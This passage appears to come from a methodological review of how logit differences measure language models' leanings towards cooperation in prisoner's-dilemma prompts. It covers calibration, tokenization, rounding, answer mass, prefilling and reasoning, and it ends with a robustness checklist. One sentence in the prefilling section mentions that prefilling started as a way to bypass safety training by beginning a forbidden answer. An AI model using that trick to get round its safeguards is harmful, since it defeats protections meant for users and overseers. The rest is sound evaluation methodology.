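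The size of an effect also depends on whether we average before or after converting logits to probabilities. Suppose a new wording adds 1 to the logit difference of each of the five prompts. The mean logit difference rises by 1. The mean probability rises from 0.41 to 0.60, which is a rise of only 0.75 when converted back to logits. Statisticians call this property of odds non-collapsibility. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) derives it for medical treatments, where the average effect within patients' individual circumstances differs from the effect in the whole population, even if the treatment shifts everyone's log-odds equally. The two agree when the treatment has no effect. Two studies can therefore report different effects for the same change of wording without contradicting each other if one averages logits and the other averages probabilities.

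Ratios are even more sensitive to the averaging method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a test in which Wang and colleagues had disabled most of GPT-2 small and measured how much of the logit difference remained. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing, which gave 87%. Miller and colleagues divided on each prompt before averaging the percentages, which gave a substantially higher result. On some prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

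Suppose an intervention changes the logit difference from 4 to 2 on one prompt and from 0.1 to 1.1 on another. The new values are 50% and 1,100% of the originals, which average to 575%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.55 / 2.05, or 76%. Dividing first gives great weight to prompts on which the model was almost indifferent before the intervention, so averaging first is usually better when logit differences are often near zero.

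A researcher can also average over many answer tokens within a single prompt. Punzo and colleagues took the mean logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted the mean logit of a similar number of nouns for things. This makes the result less sensitive to the peculiarities of any one noun, but it gives every noun the same weight, however improbable. After "The ship was maneuvered by the", a rise of 5 in the logit of "captain" would move the average of 400 nouns by only 0.0125, even if "captain" then held most of the probability. For synonyms of "cooperate", the summed form of the logit difference gives more weight to the words the model is likely to use.

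### Subtracting a neutral prompt

If a model favours "Cooperate" whatever the game, an obvious remedy is to measure that preference on a prompt without a game and subtract it. *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper on GPT-3, made this method popular under the name contextual calibration. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) replaces the text that the model should classify with something free of content, such as "N/A", and leaves the rest of the prompt as it is. Any preference that remains counts as bias. The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability under the neutral prompt n, which for two answers is a subtraction of logit differences:

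corrected LD = LD(game) − LD(n)

Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, the correction that Holtzman and colleagues proposed for surface-form competition, has a different rationale. It divides the probability of an answer after the full prompt by its probability after a short, general phrase, usually the prompt's last few words:

score(answer) = log[P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | short phrase)]

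The difference between the scores of two answers is again LD(game) − LD(n), where the neutral prompt n is the short phrase. For a two-action game, the methods therefore differ only in their neutral prompt.

That choice can change the sign of the result. Suppose a model has a logit difference of +0.50 on a prisoner's dilemma, and a researcher tries several neutral prompts.

| Neutral prompt | Its logit difference | Corrected result |
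|---|---|---|
| "N/A" in place of every payoff | +1.10 | −0.60 |
| The word "mask" in brackets in place of every payoff | +0.62 | −0.12 |
| Payoffs left blank | −0.41 | +0.91 |
| The three above, probabilities averaged | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Only the last words, "I choose to" | +1.39 | −0.89 |

The correction reverses the sign for three of the five baselines. *Calibrate Before Use* averages over three neutral inputs like those in the first three rows, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Here, the average is close to zero only because positive and negative values nearly cancel.

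Later papers give reasons to doubt that any input is neutral. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that in a test for hateful language, "N/A" should favour the label "non-hate", so treating this preference as bias makes the results worse. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model tended to predict a match, probably because the two texts were identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the test data and averages over several draws, but *Batch Calibration* found that this also failed on the matching task.

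A game without payoffs has the same difficulty as the test for hateful language. Cooperating is a sensible default when nothing is at stake, and a model that does so shows a leaning the researcher may want to keep. The subtraction removes this leaning along with any preference for the word. A corrected value of −0.60 therefore means the payoffs made cooperation less likely than it was with "N/A" in their place. The model still favours cooperation in the actual game, where its uncorrected value is +0.50.

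Multiple-choice tests at least have right answers, so we can check whether a correction helped. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy, in per cent, on four of the datasets that Holtzman and colleagues used. For the middle column, each answer's log-probability was divided by its number of tokens.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Average per token | Domain-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
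| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Each method scores highest on at least one dataset. Contextual calibration was no more consistent, doing worse than the domain-conditional score on a test of logical entailment (57.8% against 64.3%) but better on film reviews (75.8% against 71.4%). A prisoner's dilemma has no right answers for choosing between corrections, so reports should give both the corrected and uncorrected logit differences, along with the exact neutral prompt. Counterbalancing is better for label and position preferences because it measures them in the game itself.

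### Answers of unequal length

A common way to correct for the disadvantage of long answers is to divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, but this can also change which of two action names scores higher.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Cooperate" into three pieces with probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90, and keeps "Defect" as a single token with a probability of 0.25. The whole word "Cooperate" then has a probability of 0.162.

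| Method | Cooperate | Defect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.82 | −1.39 | −0.43 |
| Average per token | −0.61 | −1.39 | +0.78 |
| Average per letter | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.03 |

The average per token favours "Cooperate" because the later pieces of a word are easy to predict once it has begun, so they add little to the total but increase the number it is divided by. Another tokenizer could split the word into two pieces or leave it whole, which would change the correction without any change in the model's preference.

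Only the first row is a logit difference as used so far, because exp(−0.43) is the ratio of the two words' probabilities. The averages can't be interpreted this way, though they can still be useful for choosing between long continuations, as the HellaSwag results suggest. For two fixed action names, the sum describes what the model would write.

Better labels remove the need for a correction. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, note that log-probabilities depend on word frequency, length and tokenization, and that the usual safeguard is to compare minimal pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", which use the same words in a different order. The closest equivalent in a game is a pair of single-token labels swapped between the two actions.

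### Temperature and comparisons between models

A temperature of 2 halves every logit difference, and models can differ in scale even before any temperature is applied. If one model's logits are always twice another's, its logit differences are also twice as large, although both models rank every pair of answers identically. Using log-probabilities doesn't remove this difference in scale, because the difference between two answers' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

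At a fixed temperature, a larger logit difference still means a real difference in behaviour. At temperature 1, a model with a logit difference of +1 chooses "Cooperate" 73% of the time and a model at +2 does so 88% of the time, if they always give one of the two answers. But the second model may have larger logit differences in general, including when it favours defection. Sampling the second model at temperature 2 while keeping the first at temperature 1 would remove the gap.

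Punzo and colleagues measured the same pairs of phrases in four models, and their results show that a single scale factor may not be enough. For each pair, they took the logit difference on a phrase that suits a person and subtracted the logit difference on a phrase that suits a thing.

| Pair of phrases | GPT-2 | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree was planted / choked by the | 3.52 | 3.46 | 3.27 | 5.24 |
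| The robe was tailored / faded by the | 3.42 | 4.22 | 4.12 | 4.45 |
| The appeal was reviewed / blocked by the | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Gemma's value is 1.6 times Llama's for the first pair, 1.1 times for the second and 0.5 times for the third, so no rescaling of one model's logits would make all three agree. These ratios are rough because the researchers picked the pairs as extreme cases and each model had a slightly different list of nouns.

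The strength of an intervention is also hard to compare across models. Shi added a vector with a strength of up to 60 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, because the two models' internal values differ so much in size. She therefore matched the vector's length relative to those values.

For cooperation, payoffs can supply a common unit. Suppose model A has a logit difference of +0.4, which falls by 0.2 for each point taken off the payoff for cooperating. Model B has +0.8, which falls by 0.4 per point. In both cases, removing two points would make the model indifferent:

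0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 points

Any scale factor applied to all of a model's logits cancels in this ratio. The method assumes that the logit difference changes roughly linearly with payoffs, and it fails for models that barely respond to payoffs, such as the Llama 3.1 base model in *COOPSHIFT*. Label and position preferences also have to be cancelled first, or the result will include them, converted to points.

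### Rounding

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size.

| Size of the logit | Step in bfloat16 |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0.03125 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 |

Logits of 21.32 and 21.30 round to 21.375 and 21.25, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.125. Logits of 21.30 and 21.20 both round to 21.25, so a difference of 0.10 disappears. Adding a constant to every logit would leave the exact difference unchanged, but it could move both logits into a range with larger rounding steps.

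Rounding two final logits can make them tie but can't reverse their order. If they tie, the choice at temperature 0 may depend on which token the software checks first. Rounding in earlier layers can reverse the order, because small errors there pass through the rest of the network.

Published figures sometimes show signs of rounding. The logit differences that Zeng and colleagues report for questions about images include −0.234, +0.156 and +1.297. To three decimals, these equal −15/64, 10/64 and 83/64. Unrounded values would rarely all fall so close to multiples of 1/64, so these probably come from rounded logits.

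Rounding errors matter most when the effect is small and there are few prompts. In Llama-3-8B, the hint, the game's name and the payoff scale shifted the logit difference by at most 0.15. On a single prompt, that would be little more than one rounding step, which is 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32. Averaging reduces the error if the logits vary from prompt to prompt. Rounding both logits to steps of 0.125 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to a single logit difference, but only about 0.005 to the mean of a hundred.

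A researcher can avoid rounding the logits by using 32-bit precision for the last multiplication, which computes them from the residual stream. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards does not restore the lost digits. Running the whole model in 32 bits also removes most of the error from earlier layers, but it takes more memory and time. A researcher can rerun a few prompts this way to check whether a small logit difference keeps its sign.

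## Whether the readout predicts what the model does

A logit difference and a cooperation rate can point to different behavior even when a researcher has balanced the labels and averaged sensibly. The model may be about to write something other than either action, reason before choosing, or refuse to choose.

### When the next token is neither action

Using their plain-text prompts, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recorded the readout and the next eight tokens Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated at temperature 0. They did this with no intervention and while adding their cooperation vector to the residual stream at several strengths.

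| Strength of the added vector | Two-token probability of "Cooperate" | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.042 | One non-Latin token, eight times |
| −5 | 0.005 | ". My response: (to be filled" |
| None | 0.376 | "Please respond with your answer. I" |
| +10 | 0.818 | Broken English |
| +40 | 0.953 | One non-Latin token, eight times |

With no steering vector, the model is not about to name either action, yet the readout converts to a logit difference of −0.51, which looks like a moderate leaning towards defection. At steering strength +40, the readout favours "Cooperate" by 20 to 1, but the model writes nonsense. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore treat the extreme strengths as stress tests and limit their claims about steering to the readout.

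The published two-token probabilities don't show the answer mass, but the text sets an upper limit on it. Let m be the answer mass and q the two-token probability of the more probable action, so that this action has a full probability of mq. Some other token scored higher, so that token's probability is at least mq. It also cannot exceed 1 − m, which is all the probability outside the two actions. Therefore

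mq ≤ 1 − m, which gives m ≤ 1 / (1 + q)

Here q is 1 − 0.376 = 0.624, so the answer mass was at most about 0.62. It could have been far lower.

The answer mass also limits what a readout can tell us about the cooperation rate. Suppose the model keeps to any action it names at once, and that all its other replies choose an action eventually. If p is the two-token probability of "Cooperate", the cooperation rate at temperature 1 is lowest when every delayed reply ends in defection and highest when every one ends in cooperation:

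mp ≤ cooperation rate ≤ 1 − m(1 − p)

The table applies this to a readout of 0.376.

| Answer mass | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 38% |
| 0.62 | 23% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 99% |

The readout alone doesn't rule out that the model cooperates in most of its replies to these prompts, even if the answer mass is as high as the text allows.

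### Ending the prompt just before the action

A prompt can make the model very likely to name an action. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) described a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a choice between two investments, "project green" for cooperation and "project blue" for defection. The prompt listed the choices from three earlier rounds and ended with "your choice: project", so a colour was the natural next word. In one printed example, "green" has a probability of 56.15% and "blue" 43.04%. The logit difference is +0.27 and the answer mass is 99.2%, so the cooperation rate for that prompt is between 56.2% and 57.0%.

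Chojnacki then changed the models' internal values using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those values down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. He added or subtracted one feature at a time, choosing strengths that left nearly all the probability on the two colours. He had to check this because a small change to an unrelated feature could reduce their combined probability almost to zero.

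In Gemma-2B, adding a feature that responds to the idea of sacrifice gave an average defection probability of 22% over all 64 possible three-round histories, and subtracting it gave 69%. The answer mass stayed high, so these figures should be close to the shares of next moves that the model would sample. We can't conclude the same about the 0.953 that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured at strength +40.

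However, a high answer mass does not explain why the model prefers one action. Chojnacki also tested the feature for the word "green". Adding it gave a defection probability of 23%, and subtracting it gave 95%. This change was larger than the one from the sacrifice feature, and the label alone could explain it, since green meant cooperation in every prompt.

### First tokens and written answers in 2024

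Low answer mass makes the readout least reliable when replies that begin with something other than an answer token tend to reach a different choice. Two 2024 studies of multiple-choice questions measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option the model chose in its written reply.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 opinion-survey questions to six instruction-tuned models, showing each question with ten option orders. They trained a classifier to read the replies, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time. The first-token choice differed from the choice in the written reply in as many as 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

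They found similar rates on MMLU, a quiz on school and professional subjects. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma 7B, which had the highest rate. The last two columns of the table give each model's accuracy under the two methods.

| Model | Mismatch | First-token accuracy | Written accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
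| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Models that began with the requested letter had low mismatch rates and lost almost no accuracy. The others often began with something else. Llama 2 started with a space and Gemma usually started with "Answer:", so the letter came only at the second or third token. Reading the later token made the results slightly steadier, but they were still less steady than the written answers.

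Refusals were another cause. The smallest Llama 2 refused to answer roughly half of the opinion questions. A first-token readout still returns a preferred option when the model refuses, because one of the answer letters always scores highest. A model has little reason to refuse a question about an abstract payoff table, but it might refuse one about a story involving autonomous weapons.

Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* measures this with entropy, which is 0 bits if a model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it divides its answers evenly between two. For Gemma 7B, the entropy was 0.87 bits for first-token answers and 0.56 bits for written answers. For Mistral 7B, whose two kinds of answer usually agreed, it was 0.52 bits for both.

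An example answer in the prompt could distort a model's first token more than its written answer. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to begin with a single letter. Its written answers were more evenly spread. The history in a repeated game contains many such example answers.

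These are old models, and their mismatch rates are weak evidence of how often a current model's written answer in a game would differ from its first token. Mismatch rates also depend on the number of options. If first tokens carried no information about the written answer, they would differ from it about 75% of the time with four evenly used options, but only 50% with two.

### Starting the reply for the model

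If the model tends to open with words other than the answer tokens, a researcher can prefill the start of its turn with a phrase such as "My answer is", which the model then continues as though it had written the phrase itself. Prefilling began as a way to get around safety training by starting a forbidden answer for the model.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested output prefilling on eight models and 14 benchmarks. Their main prefix was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ". The table shows how often the top-scoring token on MMLU was a valid option letter, and the average gain in accuracy across all 14 benchmarks.

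| Model | Valid first token, no prefix | Valid first token, with prefix | Average accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 6.0 points |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 2.4 points |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 3.0 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 7.3 points |

Average gains from prefilling across the eight models ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Telling the model in the question to answer only with one of the options was less reliable, and lowered Ministral's MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%. Even with the prefix, Phi-4's top token was something other than an option letter on more than half of the MMLU questions, so studies that use prefilling still need to report the answer mass.

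A prefix also helps with replies whose first token is a valid letter but not an answer, which the answer mass cannot detect. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. In a game where A stands for cooperation, "A rational player would defect" would be scored as cooperation. To look for this problem, the researchers counted how many different tokens followed a valid letter, relative to how often a valid letter came first. The prefix reduced this ratio in every reported case, which suggests that the letter was more often a complete answer.

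The accuracy gains also show the main risk, which is that the prefix can change which option scores highest. The standard method already ignores every token except the option letters, so raising their total probability can't by itself improve accuracy. The prefix must have changed which letter scored highest, and for Gemma 2 9B it did so on at least a quarter of the questions on average. We can check that most of these changes were improvements because quiz questions have correct answers, but in a prisoner's dilemma we would see only that the choice had changed.

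The prefix also made some quiz results worse. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, it lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%. The plain instruction to answer with an option lowered it almost as much (to 65.7%), so the drop may come more from demanding an immediate letter than from the wording of the prefix.

A prefilled readout is best understood as the answer after one particular opening. The overall cooperation rate is an average over every opening the model might use:

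P(cooperate) = Σ P(opening) × P(cooperate | opening)

In the following invented example, the model usually begins with "I" or "Let".

| Opening | Probability | Chance that the reply chooses cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | 0.06 | 100% |
| "Defect" | 0.04 | 0% |
| "I" | 0.50 | 30% |
| "Let" | 0.40 | 20% |

The logit difference between the two action tokens is +0.41, but the model would cooperate in only 29% of its replies, which corresponds to a logit difference of −0.90. If the readout after a prefix beginning with "I" gave about the same chance of cooperation (30%), it would predict the model's behaviour much better than the readout without a prefix.

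The prefix should therefore resemble what the model would write anyway. "The correct option is", which Cappelletti and colleagues also suggest, implies that the question has a right answer. That is harmless in a quiz, but in a game it may favour the textbook solution. "I choose" doesn't imply this, and it also avoids the trailing-space problem of their main prefix.

### How much variation comes from the scoring method

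If first tokens are a poor guide to written answers, some of the sensitivity to prompt templates may come from the readout itself. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this argument for language models in general in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks in 12 templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, in whether letters or numbers marked the options, and in how they asked for a response.

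Hua and colleagues scored the four open-weight models on the three multiple-choice benchmarks in two ways. Likelihood scoring took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In the other method, the model wrote a reply, and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with the correct answer. They then calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy over the 12 templates.

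The contrast was largest for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the science quiz. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 when using the judge. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so with the worst template the option probabilities gave almost no information about how well the model could answer the questions.

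The ranking of the models by accuracy also became more stable. For each pair of templates, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Written answers, same four models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge, so the stability doesn't depend on one particular judge. It doesn't require a judge either. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rankings from the usual answer-checking program, which can recognise equivalent expressions, were as stable as those from the judge (0.96 for both).

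This is strong evidence that likelihood scoring can exaggerate the effect of a template. The evidence that written answers are stable is weaker, because accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark in all 12 templates, or 600 replies per benchmark. The replies were either right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12 for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those in GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test.

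A game in which the model is nearly indifferent is probably more like the hard questions than the easy ones. Gemma 2 answered about 90% of ARC-Challenge correctly, so a modest shift caused by the template would not have changed its answer on most of those questions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report logit differences as small as +0.36 in the prisoner's dilemma, which a similar shift could more easily reverse.

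Larger changes to the question affect written answers more. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 quiz items as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each. They counted an item as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. GLM4-9B solved only 12.08% of the test items in all four formats, and 19.61% after training on all four. Some of this inconsistency is expected, since recalling an answer is harder than recognising it in a list.

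Neither study tested games, but the effect of action names on sampled play is consistent with their findings. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, the three larger models went from almost full cooperation to about half when Circle and Square replaced the usual words. These models named their moves in written replies, so scoring the text instead of the logits would not have removed the difference. In Huang's moral dilemmas, however, free-text replies and averaged yes-or-no answers mostly agreed, so a question's form need not change the answer once a researcher has cancelled the biases.

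### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now reason at length before they act, so a readout taken at the end of the prompt misses this reasoning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took their readouts at the end of a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking, but they report that ranking three models by their final readouts gave the same order as ranking them by how they played after reasoning.

Their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative readout, 0.821, but it defected in every round after step-by-step reasoning. They describe its distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, in line with the readout, but on their scale 0 means mutual defection in this game and 2 means full cooperation.

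The table converts their published distances into approximate cooperation rates, assuming both players cooperated equally often. The step-by-step figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from the May version of the paper.

| Model | Logit difference | Immediate answer | Step by step | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.43 | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.36 | 100% | 4% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | +1.52 | 100% | 0% | 47% |

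Reading the distance correctly changes the rank correlation between the readouts and play after step-by-step reasoning from +1 to −0.5. Either number means little, because all three models defected in at least 96% of those rounds and so barely differed, and two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

The error removes the evidence that the readout predicts what these models do after reasoning. It does not affect the steering and clamping results, which concern the readout itself. The readouts fit immediate answers better, since the sign of the logit difference matches whether each of the three models mostly cooperates or defects. This support is modest because the games and the readouts used different prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter model's cooperation rate could change greatly while its readout barely changed.

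Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round, in none, or in about half, depending on the last line of the prompt, so no single readout taken before reasoning could have predicted the results in all three columns. The lines for step-by-step and private reasoning differ mainly in a promise that the opponent will not see the reasoning.

A researcher can instead take the readout after the reasoning. This means sampling a number of reasoning texts, adding the same closing phrase to each, such as "Final answer:", and reading the two action tokens there. The cooperation rate is then the average over reasoning texts r:

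P(cooperate) = Σ P(r) × P(cooperate | r)

Suppose that 7 of 20 texts argue for cooperation and give it a two-token probability of 0.99, while the other 13 argue for defection and give cooperation 0.01. The average probability of cooperation is 0.35, which corresponds to a logit difference of −0.61. Averaging the 20 logit differences instead gives −1.38, which mostly reflects how strongly each text favored one answer over the other.

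This method loses most of the statistical advantage of logits. In the example, the estimated cooperation rate has a standard error of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 10.7 if the researcher had counted the 20 final answers. Almost all the uncertainty comes from which reasoning texts the model happened to write, so the researcher can reduce it only by sampling more texts. Reading the tokens helps more when the reasoning often ends without a clear decision. The closing phrase is also a form of prefilling, so it can change the model's choice as other prefilled text can.

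### From one move to a whole game

A readout that correctly predicts one move can still predict a repeated game poorly, because each move becomes part of the next prompt. Before the steering experiments, Chojnacki ran 250 games of up to 50 rounds between Mixtral 8x7B and an opponent that defected at random with a fixed probability. When the opponent always cooperated, Mixtral's games fell into two groups. It defected in about 20% of rounds in one group and about 80% in the other.

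Chojnacki attributes the split to sampling at a temperature of 0.1, since the instructions and the opponent's moves were the same. Sampling at that temperature is nearly deterministic unless the two actions are almost tied. Dividing by the temperature turns a logit difference of +0.1 into +1, so the model cooperates 73% of the time, and turns +0.5 into +5, so it cooperates 99% of the time. A near tie in an early round could still produce the two groups if the model tends to repeat its own earlier moves.

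For example, suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.6 in the first round. In each later round, it cooperates with probability 0.9 if it cooperated in the first round and 0.2 if it defected. Its long games will have cooperation rates near 90% or 20%, and almost none will be near the 60% from the first-round readout.

A model's choices also depend on its partner. In the May version of their paper, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired different models with each other and asked for immediate answers. Llama-3-70B and the two Qwen models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with one another. Against Llama-3-8B, which defected in 98% of rounds, the published distance of 0.063 implies that each cooperated in only about two of 50 rounds.

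Those games also make Llama-3-70B's readout of 0.821 harder to interpret. If its readout prompts contained the same invented rounds of mutual defection as the smaller model's, they described much the same situation as a game against Llama-3-8B. The readout favours cooperation by more than 4 to 1, but the model almost always defected when it played. The different prompts could explain this, but the readout did not predict how this model played.

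Chojnacki's use of all 64 three-round histories is a better basis for predicting a repeated game. With a readout for every history and a rule for how the opponent plays, a researcher can calculate how likely each history is and weight its cooperation probability by that likelihood. The number of histories quadruples with each round, so beyond a few rounds it is easier to have the model play the games.

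### What commercial interfaces leave out

Much of this checking requires the full next-token distribution, which companies often do not provide for their models. Hua and colleagues, for instance, used likelihood scoring only for their four open-weight models and written answers for the three commercial ones.

Some interfaces return the log-probabilities of only the 20 most probable tokens. If both actions are on the list, the logit difference is exact. If "Cooperate" is on it and "Defect" is missing, we know only that "Defect" is no more probable than the last token listed. With "Cooperate" at 0.90 and the last token at 0.0002, the logit difference is at least log(0.90 / 0.0002), or +8.4, which is enough to show a strong preference for "Cooperate". With "Cooperate" at 0.004 and the last token at 0.003, it is at least +0.29, but could be almost any larger value. If both actions are missing,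 we can't tell which is more probable, only that the answer mass is very small.

Leaving out the incomplete prompts biases the result, because an action is most likely to be missing when the model strongly favours the other one. Suppose 80 prompts have a logit difference of +1, and on 20 more "Defect" is missing and the difference is at least +8. The 80 complete prompts have a mean of +1, but the mean of all 100 is at least +2.4. The median of all 100 is +1 whatever the missing values are. The mean two-token probability is about 0.78 and barely depends on the missing values, because a logit difference of +8 already corresponds to a probability of 0.9997.

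When an interface provides no probabilities, the logit difference has to be estimated from the cooperation rate in sampled answers. With n answers and a true rate p, the standard error of that estimate is roughly 1 / √(np(1 − p)). For a hundred answers, the error is about 0.20 logits when p is 0.50 and 0.46 when p is 0.95. If the model never cooperates in a hundred answers, its true rate is probably below 3%, which puts the logit difference below about −3.5, but it could be −4 or −10.

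## How to check that a measurement is robust

A researcher can catch most of the errors described so far with six checks. Their order matters because averaging over more prompts does not correct a measurement taken from the wrong token.

### Six checks in order

| Check | Error it catches | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the answer tokens and the exact end of the prompt | Reading a spelling the model would not write there | The chosen token is not the natural next one, or both labels begin with the same token |
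| 2. Record the answer mass | Comparing two words when the model is about to write a third | The remaining probability could reverse the sign |
| 3. Cross labels with positions | Mistaking a pull towards a letter or a place for a stance | The two label orders give stances with opposite signs |
| 4. Use several label sets and a family of templates | Mistaking the effect of one wording for the model's leaning | The interval over templates includes zero, or label sets disagree in sign |
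| 5. Vary the payoffs | Mistaking a fixed habit for a response to the game | The reading does not rise when cooperating pays more |
| 6. Compare with sampled answers | Mistaking a next-token preference for behaviour | The sampled rate is outside the range that the readout allows |

Stopping means the researcher does not yet interpret the logit difference as a leaning. If check 1 or 2 fails, the researcher usually changes the prompt ending or adds spellings to the list, then restarts the checks. Failure at a later check may itself be a finding, for example that the model's leaning depends on the template.

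For check 1, the researcher publishes the ID of every answer token and the last few characters of the prompt, including any space or line break. Tokenizing the prompt and answer as one string should give the same tokens as the prompt alone, followed by the chosen answer token. IDs differ between tokenizers, so the researcher lists them separately for each model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a written standard for multiple-choice tests, puts a space before each letter in the list of options so that the letter is the same token there and in the answer.

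How much answer mass is enough depends on the size of the logit difference. By the rule that Wiegreffe and colleagues derived for synonyms, the sign is safe if the probability outside the two answer tokens, 1 − m, is smaller than the gap between them, which gives

m > 1 / (1 + |2p − 1|)

where p is the two-token probability. A logit difference of 2 needs an answer mass above 0.57, a difference of 0.4 needs 0.84, and a difference of 0.1 needs 0.95. The researcher should apply this to each prompt, because a good average can hide one template in which the model rarely names an action.

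Check 3 repeats the four-cell design for each pair of labels. An interaction large enough to give the two label orders opposite signs is a reason to stop, but a strong bias towards A is not.

The templates for check 4 should differ in ways unrelated to the decision. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, recommends six to ten wordings and asks for two experts to confirm that they are equivalent. Near-identical paraphrases make a result look more stable than it is, and a paraphrase that adds a criterion changes what is measured. In a game, an instruction to maximise one's own payoff adds a criterion, so prompts with and without it need separate analyses.

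One unsuitable prompt wording can account for most of the variance in an estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% for four wordings on the MMLU quiz. Wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in the estimate. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained by wording to 70%. Messing excluded this wording because it broke a rule about answer format. In a cooperation study, a minimum answer mass can serve as the rule, provided the researcher applies it before looking at the logit differences.

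The payoffs in check 5 should include Harmony, a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Swapping 3 with 5 and 0 with 1 in the usual table produces this game.

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, you cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, you defect | 5 | 1 |
| Harmony, you cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| Harmony, you defect | 3 | 0 |

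Both prompts contain the same four numbers, so any difference between the two results has to come from the numbers' positions. With neutral, crossed labels, a model that ignores the payoffs will have a stance near zero in both games, because nothing else marks one action as cooperative. With Cooperate and Defect as labels, a model could score +2 in both games either because it favours the word "Cooperate" or because it firmly prefers cooperating. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher has to swap the consequences of the two words, as Ong did.

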